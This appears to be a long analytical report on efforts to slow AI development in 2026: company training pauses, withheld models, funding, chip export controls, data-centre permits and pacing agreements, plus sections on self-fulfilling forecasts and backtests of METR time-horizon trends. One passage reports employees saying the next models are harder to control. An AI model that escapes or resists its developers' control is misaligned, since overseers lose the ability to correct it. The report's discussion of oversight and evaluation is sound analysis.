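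Some independent evidence supports OpenAI's account that it used the September pause for security work. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. This evidence can't show how much training the company gave up.

Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors before presenting it as a safety measure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that the company's share prospectus of 26 October listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business. The post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But only Anthropic knew the pre-training run's original start date, and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. It released new versions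 of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, while the run was still delayed.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also finish a model and decide not to release it. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. If the two models have similar abilities, the decision delayed customers' access to those abilities by weeks at most.

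Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. That loss makes the delay hard to explain as marketing, although the account of the loss comes from Anthropic itself.

Withholding a model has little direct effect on research if the developer keeps using it internally. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports on an investigation by the news site Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said the companies' next models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything released, but harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. The companies were considering keeping future models inside the laboratory or stopping the training of more advanced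 ones. Neither company had adopted either policy for its whole next generation of models.

Keeping models inside the laboratory would mainly change who benefits from them. Exame reports that a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, has already presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system internal does not eliminate its risks. Forecasts based on released models would also increasingly underestimate what AI can do as the gap between internal and public systems grew.

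### What investors can stop

Investors control the money for chips, and the companies they fund don't yet earn enough to pay for their own expansion. Liu cites foreign press reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Its costs therefore rose from $15 billion to $19 billion, and revenue covered only about a third of the second-quarter total. Some of those costs may not have involved cash, but OpenAI still depended heavily on outside money.

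Some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster, with more than $11.5 billion in revenue in the same quarter. This is one way that funding could stop for a single company while continuing for the industry. Investors who lose confidence in OpenAI may buy shares in Anthropic instead, and the chips would then go to a different developer.

So far investors have not punished restraint. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record. That would pay for about two years of compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate of spending. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. However, funds that track a major share index had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

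A loss of confidence in the whole industry would slow AI more than any of the 2026 pauses. If the large technology companies could raise spending only as fast as their operating cash flow, annual sales of computing power would grow 1.8-fold a year instead of about 2.5-fold. After one year, sales would be 28% below the faster path, or more than four months behind it, and the delay would grow by another four months each year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen in proportion in the long run, from four months to a little over six.

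Nobody has observed how a slowdown in funding would affect AI progress, because funding has kept growing. The closest thing to a test came after 2023, when growth in chip sales slowed but time horizons grew faster, probably because of reasoning models. Better methods can therefore hide the effect of slower growth in chips for a year or two.

### Export controls and the distance to China

The American government's controls on chip exports to China are the most direct attempt by any government to slow a rival's AI development by restricting its supply of compute. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the government extended the rules to cover those too.

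Amodei, who supports the controls, estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If time horizons double every four months, a lead of that length means a time horizon roughly three to eight times as long. His estimate doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the controls, since American companies also had more money and an earlier start. A better test would compare the lead before and after 2022, using systems that developers in both countries built for similar purposes.

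A short lag is compatible with a severe shortage of chips. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the compute that an American rival used to reach some level of ability. It can match the result once better methods have reduced the compute needed tenfold, or sooner if it gets more chips in the meantime. The wait depends on how quickly each of these things happens:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait if the follower's compute stays the same | Wait if it grows fourfold a year |
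|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 7 months |
| 57-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The first rate comes from research on pre-training, the second is close to the fall Rohin Shah forecast for followers, and the third is Scher's average for catching up. The tenfold shortage is only an illustration, but under most of these assumptions, controls that deprived China of nine-tenths of the compute would still leave its developers no more than about a year behind. Critics who treat a short lag as proof that the controls failed therefore expect too much of them, as do supporters who think they will keep an ability out of China permanently.

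The chip shortage matters more after a model has been developed. A country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally efficient model, so it would have fewer agents doing research or serving businesses. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to run models, but both countries benefit from them. Export controls might therefore have little effect on when China first gets a capability and a much larger effect on how widely China can use it.

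Amodei wants the United States to maintain its controls on chips while it negotiates with China on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security as bills that he supports for this purpose. Keeping the controls could make negotiation harder, since China has less reason to slow down with a country that is also trying to hold it back. But the controls also give American negotiators something to offer in return for an agreement.

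### Permits and power

Local authorities can refuse land, a building permit or a grid connection to a particular data centre, but they can't control what a developer builds elsewhere.

The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips, about 3.5% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. If officials had refused permission and the chips had stood idle, the world's supply would have fallen about two weeks behind, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year. But Amazon would probably have installed many of the chips elsewhere.

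The same refusal could hurt one developer badly. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so losing a campus of this size would have cut its computing power by about 40%. Even at the rapid rate it was adding chips that year, OpenAI would have needed more than four months to replace the lost chips. A local decision can therefore influence which company leads without much affecting the industry's progress.

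Refusing permits for data centres across a whole region would have a larger effect than a single refusal, especially if other regions did the same. A developer that loses its place in the queue for a grid connection may wait years for another. But permit conditions, such as a requirement that the developer build its own power station, may change a data centre's cost and location without reducing the number of chips in use.

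### Slowing down together

Companies that slow down alone risk losing customers and staff, so several have called for joint action. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, also supported the idea. President Trump was sceptical of slowing down.

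PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's push to move faster. If customers had switched to Meta, the pause would have been more expensive for OpenAI and less likely to encourage other firms to do the same.

Later that month, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. He also welcomed an American agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit how much compute either side uses or how capable its models become.

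Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety policy to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the policy. OpenAI's response to his September proposal partly supports this view. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI systems.

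OpenAI did not give evaluators everything Altman had promised. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of employee-level access. Joint restraint depends on companies being able to check one another, and weak inspection makes it easier to suspect a rival of cheating.

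Amodei and OpenAI now disagree about what to limit and who should enforce it. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block the training or use of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, they don't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

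OpenAI proposes to track capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss in the scaling laws. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7.2 and Gopher's about 7.4, despite the large gap in their MMLU scores. Enforcing a ceiling would therefore require measuring very small differences. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. The ceiling could also miss gains from reasoning, which don't require a model to predict text better.

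Lifland would prefer to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, and fewer chips would slow both training and experiments. But a limit on compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a fixed supply of chips would do the work of nine times as many after two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady.

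Some critics think the leading companies are making these proposals to protect themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that suited it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is very public. The accusation deserves serious attention either way, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' advantage, and an expensive testing requirement could increase it.

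### Who chooses what AI is for

Decisions about the pace of AI can also change what developers build. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) that whoever controls the inputs to AI decides its purpose. Developers train a model to do well at some objective, and choosing that objective requires control of the data, chips, energy and expertise used in training. Kasy therefore sees the main conflict as between the people who control these inputs and everyone else, more than between people and machines.

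Events in 2026 give his argument some support. Anthropic moved engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and OpenAI diverted chips to monitoring. Both companies decided which of their models the public could use. None of these choices required a new invention or a change in the global compute supply, and people outside the companies had little say in them.

However, Kasy's argument is better at explaining who gets to choose than at predicting what they will choose, because control of the inputs doesn't determine how an owner will use them. OpenAI and Meta both have enormous numbers of chips but, at least in August, chose different speeds. Owners also depend on customers and investors, who can make some objectives too expensive to pursue.

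Preventing a capability altogether would take much more than any of these decisions. The 2026 pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI replaced the model it withheld with a newer one. Amodei thinks a general halt is impossible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years.

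A lead of 6 to 12 months limits how long American companies could pause development on their own. At their present speed, Chinese developers would catch up within a year. They might slow down as they got closer, though, because they would have nothing new to copy from the leaders. That could make a pause of a year or two less dangerous for American companies than their lead suggests, but it wouldn't give them the many years that Lifland thinks they need.

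## Forecasts that change what they forecast

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 partly because it expected its next model to be dangerously good at hacking. The expectation of fast progress slowed progress slightly in that case, but expectations can also speed it up. A chip maker that expects demand to grow builds factories early, and the extra chips then make the growth possible. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome it describes. If forecasts about AI are reflexive, a trend may continue as predicted partly because people acted on the prediction.

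### A sound bank that fails

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a bank that was doing well in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, and the bank failed, although it would otherwise have survived for years. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit.

Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. Whoever made the prediction can then point to the outcome as proof that they were right all along. Merton called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", though people now usually call it a self-defeating prophecy. For example, if drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another route, the jam may never form.

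Merton also described a way to test for such effects. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. But exclusion left those workers with few jobs except those employers offered during strikes. Where unions began admitting them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which suggests that exclusion had caused it. A test like this requires comparing groups that act on the belief with groups that don't, which is hard when a whole industry relies on the same forecast.

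### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology, but it began as an observation about costs. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, until chips became so complex that defects ruined too many of them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had doubled every year. In 1965 he extended a graph with five points to predict 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

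His next forecast was less accurate. In 1975 Moore expected the number of components on a chip to keep doubling every year for about five years, then every two years. He was counting on a new kind of memory chip, but natural background radiation interfered with it, and growth slowed almost immediately despite belief in the trend. Five years of annual doubling is a 32-fold increase, but doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold increase over the same period. Chips in 1980 therefore had about a fifth or a sixth as many components as his forecast implied.

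Companies later organised their investment around Moore's law. Intel could keep up with it only if other firms developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established national and international roadmaps to set the pace of innovation. Shared dates make investment less risky for both toolmakers and chip makers. A toolmaker that spends years on a new machine loses money if chip makers aren't ready to use it, and chip makers lose money if the machine is late.

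Competition gave firms another reason to keep to the timetable. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying in 1996 that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because everyone in the industry knew that a company that progressed more slowly than the law predicted would fall behind its competitors.

The trend was therefore partly planned, but it is hard to say how much. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie complained that researchers treated Moore's law as a natural trajectory and had published almost nothing on its causes. He also described economics as "an engine, not a camera", meaning it helps produce what it describes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* applies the same idea to chips.

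The trade magazine Bits&Chips presents the opposite view. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also become exponentially cheaper, so the cause may lie in the technology itself. On this view, engineers completely cut off from the West would have found a similar trend. These comparisons are good evidence that steady improvement doesn't require a company like Intel. But the magazine accepts that the pace of improvement, which a dated forecast has to predict, might depend on the society.

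Moore's law also looks more accurate than it was, because people kept revising it. Mollick describes a series of different laws with the same name. At various times the doubling period was one year, 18 months or two years, which over a decade would give growth of about 1,000-fold, 100-fold or 32-fold. The quantity people measured also changed, from components on the cheapest chip to the density of memory chips. A forecast that people revise whenever the industry changes will seem accurate whether or not their belief in it affected the industry.

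### When a public forecast can still be right

If people react to forecasts, it might seem that a forecaster who publishes one can never be right. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year showed that this does not follow. Suppose that publishing a forecast p leads to an outcome R(p), where R describes how people respond. The forecast is correct if

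p = R(p)

*Performative Prediction* (2023) explains Simon's argument with a graph. It plots an outcome that must lie between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, against the public forecast of that outcome. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, because the outcome can't be less than 0, and end on or below it, because the outcome can't be more than 1. A curve without jumps therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, is a correct public forecast.

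If the curve has a jump, there may be no point where the forecast matches the outcome. Suppose chip sales will triple if the published forecast is for growth of 2.5 times or less, but a higher forecast will alarm the public so much that governments intervene and sales only double. Sales will then either double or triple, but forecasting either outcome produces the other, so every forecast is wrong.

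A smooth response can be written as a simple equation. Suppose a higher forecast encourages investment, so that growth is 1 + 0.6p when forecasters predict p. The only accurate forecast is then

p = 1 + 0.6p, so p = 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

Now suppose instead that a higher forecast leads to restraint and growth is 4 − 0.6p. The accurate forecast is the same:

p = 4 − 0.6p, so p = 4 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5

| Published forecast | Growth if forecasts encourage investment | Growth if forecasts lead to restraint |
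|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

We therefore can't tell from a correct forecast of 2.5 whether belief in it sped growth up or slowed it down, but incorrect forecasts are more informative. Suppose forecasters start at 2 and each year predict the growth they saw the year before. In the first case, growth rises steadily, from 2.2 to 2.32 to 2.39. In the second, it swings above and below 2.5, from 2.8 to 2.32 to 2.61. In real data, other events would probably obscure this pattern for many years.

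The equation doesn't show how fast the industry would have grown without a forecast, either. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the chance of an event as a weighted average of the forecast and the chance it would have had anyway. Growth of 1 + 0.6p fits this model if the forecast has a weight of 60% and growth would have been 2.5 without it. In that case, an accurate forecast would also be 2.5 and would not change growth. But the equation also fits an industry that would not have grown at all without the forecast.

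### Knowing how people will respond

A correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that when forecasters are unsure how strongly the outcome will respond to their forecast, their best forecast may differ from what they expect to happen. Suppose the 0.6 in the first equation is only an average, and the true value is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. A forecast of 2.5 then leads to growth of 2.0 or 3.0, with an average squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 2.0 leads to growth of 1.8 or 2.6, with an average squared error of 0.20. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should publish 2.0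 while expecting growth of 2.2, because a lower forecast reduces the effect of the uncertain response.

Rewarding accuracy can also encourage exaggeration, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening without a forecast, but a published forecast gets a 60% weight in determining the actual chance, as in the growth example. An honest forecast of 80% has an expected squared error of 0.16. Claiming certainty raises the chance to 92% and halves the expected error to 0.08, so the less honest forecast scores better.

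There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank depositors are trackers, so if they believe the forecaster, either a forecast that the bank will survive or a forecast that it will fail can come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate public forecasts are always achievable under a modern statistical definition of accuracy, but finds that they are often undesirable. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) used an older definition and found that a correct forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

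### Acting on forecasts about AI

People's expectations affect some links between compute and AI's effects much more than others. Scaling laws describe how a model's training error falls with compute, and that relationship is the same whatever people expect. But people often decide how much compute to buy years in advance, based on a forecast, so the forecast can affect how much they buy.

Developers use such forecasts. Hoffmann and colleagues used a scaling law to choose Chinchilla's size, and Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's projections for 2030. It is harder to show that scaling laws increased developers' total spending. Demand was growing faster than capacity, so developers had good reason to buy chips even without a forecast of what larger models would do.

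Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may accelerate development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They think shared timelines could help coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation, but warn that forecasters and AI laboratories belong to the same social networks and share incentives, so their errors may be correlated. These general claims are plausible, but the paper's detailed example is Moore's law rather than an investment in AI.

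There is better evidence that warnings have led to restraint. Anthropic's delay is the clearer case, since by Amodei's account no particular incident prompted it, whereas OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in. But both were short, so the warnings have probably had little effect on the overall trend. Amodei's proposal to control the pace of AI jointly would have a larger effect. It resembles the chip industry's roadmaps, except that companies would coordinate to slow down.

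A correction to a published forecast could help test whether the forecast influences chip manufacturers. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of growth in chip sales. If manufacturers then reduced their expansion plans while their orders stayed the same, that would be evidence that the published figure had influenced them. But they probably pay more attention to their customers' orders, which depend on private forecasts.

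### Anticipation and social upheaval

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, but he thinks they neglect the ways people might resist.

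People act on what they believe AI is doing, which may differ from its actual effects. Jedlička thinks that if workers blame AI for their lay-offs, it matters less whether AI caused them. Their anger can then become organised action. He imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI companies and people who have lost jobs or independence. Some may form close attachments to AI systems, while others resist what they see as a threat to their freedom. The outcome would differ in each country because of its laws, welfare system and political traditions.

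Jedlička calls the possible break a "social singularity". In his terms, the technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as the arrival of AGI. The social singularity comes when responses to that expected threshold become powerful enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. A prediction of AGI could then be self-defeating by provoking opposition that prevents AGI.

His evidence shows resistance, but not yet on that scale. He cites American screenwriters who demanded protective rules on AI in 2023, hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage training data. His historical examples include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, though he accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

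The theory is hard to test as it stands because it allows for almost any outcome. A revolt might stop AI, fail and strengthen the existing order, or break out only after decades of calm. Advanced AI might also arrive because people ignored the warnings. Jedlička doesn't claim to offer a complete predictive model, and he thinks the timing of a social singularity is hard to predict.

Mark Granovetter's 1978 work on thresholds, which Jedlička cites, helps to explain why. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will protest alone, a second will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the protest stops at one person. A survey could hardly detect the difference between these groups. Sudden mass protest is also the kind of jump that can make any public forecast wrong.

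Researchers could still test a narrower version of the theory. They would have to decide in advance what counts as redirecting AI, such as a law that keeps training compute well below its trend for several years. The 2026 delays were too brief to meet that standard. Researchers would also have to show that the people who redirected AI were reacting to what they expected from it, and not to harm it had already done.

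Comparing countries may be more practical than predicting when a break will come. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections and social security may help it absorb job losses from AI better than other places. If so, similar losses should lead to less conflict there than in the United States. Researchers could test this by measuring job losses, strikes and protests in both places.

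## Testing trend extrapolations against later data

Most forecasts about AI are too recent to check against outcomes, but a researcher can backtest a forecasting method by fitting it to data up to a past date and scoring its predictions against later data.

### How a backtest works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well past trends predict the price of solar panels. She fits a trend only to prices up to a past year, such as 1990, uses it to forecast later prices, and compares each forecast with the real price. The usual score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, so a forecast of twice the real price counts as heavily as a forecast of half. She then repeats the test from 1991, 1992 and so on, because a method can do well from one starting year by luck.

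The scores mean little without a baseline, which for a simple trend is a forecast of no change.

A backtest can easily make a method look more reliable than it is. The most common mistake is to choose trends after they have succeeded. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so its record is weak evidence about a trend picked today. Researchers may also use revised data that nobody had at the time. Tests also change, which can distort a trend. Costa logged corrections, new methods or signs of contamination (test questions leaking into training data) for several well-known AI tests, including METR's tasks and MMLU.

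### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran backtests on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer. Each had 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. They compared six formulas, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

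Moore's law: cost ∝ e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost ∝ x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the number of units ever made, and a and w are constants fitted for each technology.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. A formula that combined time and production matched past costs well but made large, erratic errors on later ones, so checking only its fit to past costs would have been misleading.

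The two laws perform alike because production of almost every technology in the sample grew exponentially. If x grows in proportion to e^(ct), Wright's law becomes cost ∝ e^(−wct), which is Moore's law with a = wc. For example, solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year while production doubled roughly every three years, and both laws describe that equally well. But if production slowed to doubling every six years, Moore's law would still predict a 10% annual fall in cost, while Wright's law would predict only about 5%.

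Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of slowing production to show which prediction is right. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, since compute has grown throughout the period they study. Agreement between the two laws adds little support to a forecast, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases their forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

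The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes backtests with different results. Zhang and others fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and every later count up to 2018 fell within the forecast range. This was an easy test because it used 44 years of data to predict only four. In a 2021 comparison covering six energy technologies, all the methods, including Moore's and Wright's laws, tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

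### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a trend forecast should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K:

y next year = y this year + μ + shock

A forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. A forecast for t years ahead can then go wrong in two ways:

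- Each of the next t years brings a new shock with variance K². These add up to K²t.
- The estimate of μ is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by t, which multiplies the variance by t² and gives K²t²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m)

For a forecast three years ahead, this gives:

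with six years of data: 3 + 9/6 = 4.5 times K²

with two years of data: 3 + 9/2 = 7.5 times K²

The typical error is the square root of the variance, or 2.1K with six years of data and 2.7K with two. Transistor prices had a K of 0.24, so after three years the typical error would be a factor of 1.7 with six years of data and 1.9 with two. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and much less steadily, with a K of 0.83, so the typical error over the same period would be a factor of nearly 6 with six years of data and almost 10 with two.

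These figures apply only if the forecaster already knows K. Estimating K from the same six yearly changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by 5/3. With three changes or fewer, that expected squared error has no finite value, so a forecaster with only two years of data has to use a K estimated from other technologies.

To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the formula predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. For a typical technology, using more past data improved the forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tested on a reasonable number of technologies.

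However, the test excluded 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to leave out. The results therefore apply to technologies that people already know will improve.

The formula gives reason for caution about AI trends fitted only to data since 2024. At the start of 2026, such a trend covered two years, so uncertainty about the growth rate would account for 60% of the variance in a three-year forecast, compared with a third for a trend with six years of data. Measuring more AI models within those two years would help to estimate K and reduce measurement error. It would not otherwise make the estimated growth rate more precise, because in the statistical model behind the formula that estimate depends only on the first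 and last points. Forecasters should still discard the older data if the growth rate changed in 2024, but they can't use the formula to determine whether it did.

### METR's trend a year later

METR's 2025 study found that the time horizon of leading AI systems doubled every 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged task set. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so the trend predicts:

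60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The same calculation works for the leading models released in between:

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, in minutes | Measured, in minutes | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 | 121 | 1.7 |
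| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 | 214 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 | 320 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 | 719 | 3.8 |

Extrapolating the trend predicted slower progress than occurred every time, but it was still more accurate than assuming no improvement. That assumption would have been wrong about Opus 4.6 by a factor of 12, and using the trend reduced the error by nearly half on a logarithmic scale.

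The miss may not be unusual by the standards of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that K tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster. Extending their fitted line to a horizon that doubles every 207 days gives a K of about 0.95. With six years of data, a 95% range for Opus 4.6 would then have run from about half an hour to 22 hours. This estimate goes beyond what they studied, which was costs, none of which fell that quickly. The range would have included the correct value but been too wide to be useful for planning.

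The measurements are also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes would raise the forecasts for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 to 184 and 264 minutes, fairly close to the measured results, but the forecast for Opus 4.6 would still be only 5.6 hours. METR also fitted the 207-day trend to an older set of tasks than the one it used for the later measurements. Adjusting for the difference in scale that Costa measured between the two sets raises the Opus 4.6 forecast from 3.2 to 4 hours.

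METR also revised its calculations. In March 2026 it corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the other measurements in the table do not. Further choices could lower the Opus 4.6 result:

- Using only tasks that METR has kept private gives 7 hours and 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
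- Other reasonable curves relating task length to success reduce recent horizons by up to 35%.
- Errors in the human completion times may have inflated the horizons of leading models by enough to justify a cut of about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

No single adjustment would reduce the result to 3.2 hours, since even a 60% cut leaves 4.8 hours. Applying all three, with the 30% figure for the last, would leave about 3.3 hours. But the adjustments probably overlap, and some would also lower the starting value. METR found that reasonable choices generally give results within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. The horizon therefore probably grew faster than the old trend, but how much faster is uncertain.

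The time horizon doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. This speed-up is surprising because Nguyen and Fithian found that the horizon is harder to lengthen beyond 30 minutes than between 2 and 30 minutes. They also showed that a more flexible curve better predicts success on tasks left out of the fit. That result tests the measurements, but it can't show whether future models will stay on the trend, because the calculation doesn't use release dates.

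### Old data or recent data

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 283 days after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extrapolated from there, the trend since 2019 predicts a horizon of about 15 hours for the new model, and the trend since 2024 predicts about 48 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours.

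The recent trend came much closer, although it was based on only two years of data. If the March correction lowered the starting value by the full 20%, the forecast from this trend would have been 39 hours. This is a single result, reported second-hand and from a test with new, longer tasks. It doesn't contradict Farmer and Lafond's finding that more data usually helps, because that finding is an average over many technologies, and AI development seems to have changed pace when reasoning models arrived. Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, so researchers didn't choose that year as the turning point entirely in hindsight.

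A trend fitted to the whole record responds slowly when growth speeds up. After a year of much faster growth, Dror Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, still gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the full period, not much shorter than the 207 days in the original study.

Compromising between the trends did not work well either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that the long trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but chose a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration. The employee made this forecast on 14 January and, in the post written a month later, already considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

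The recent trend may also fail to hold. In one of the paths plotted in *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, so there is no sign of that slowdown so far.

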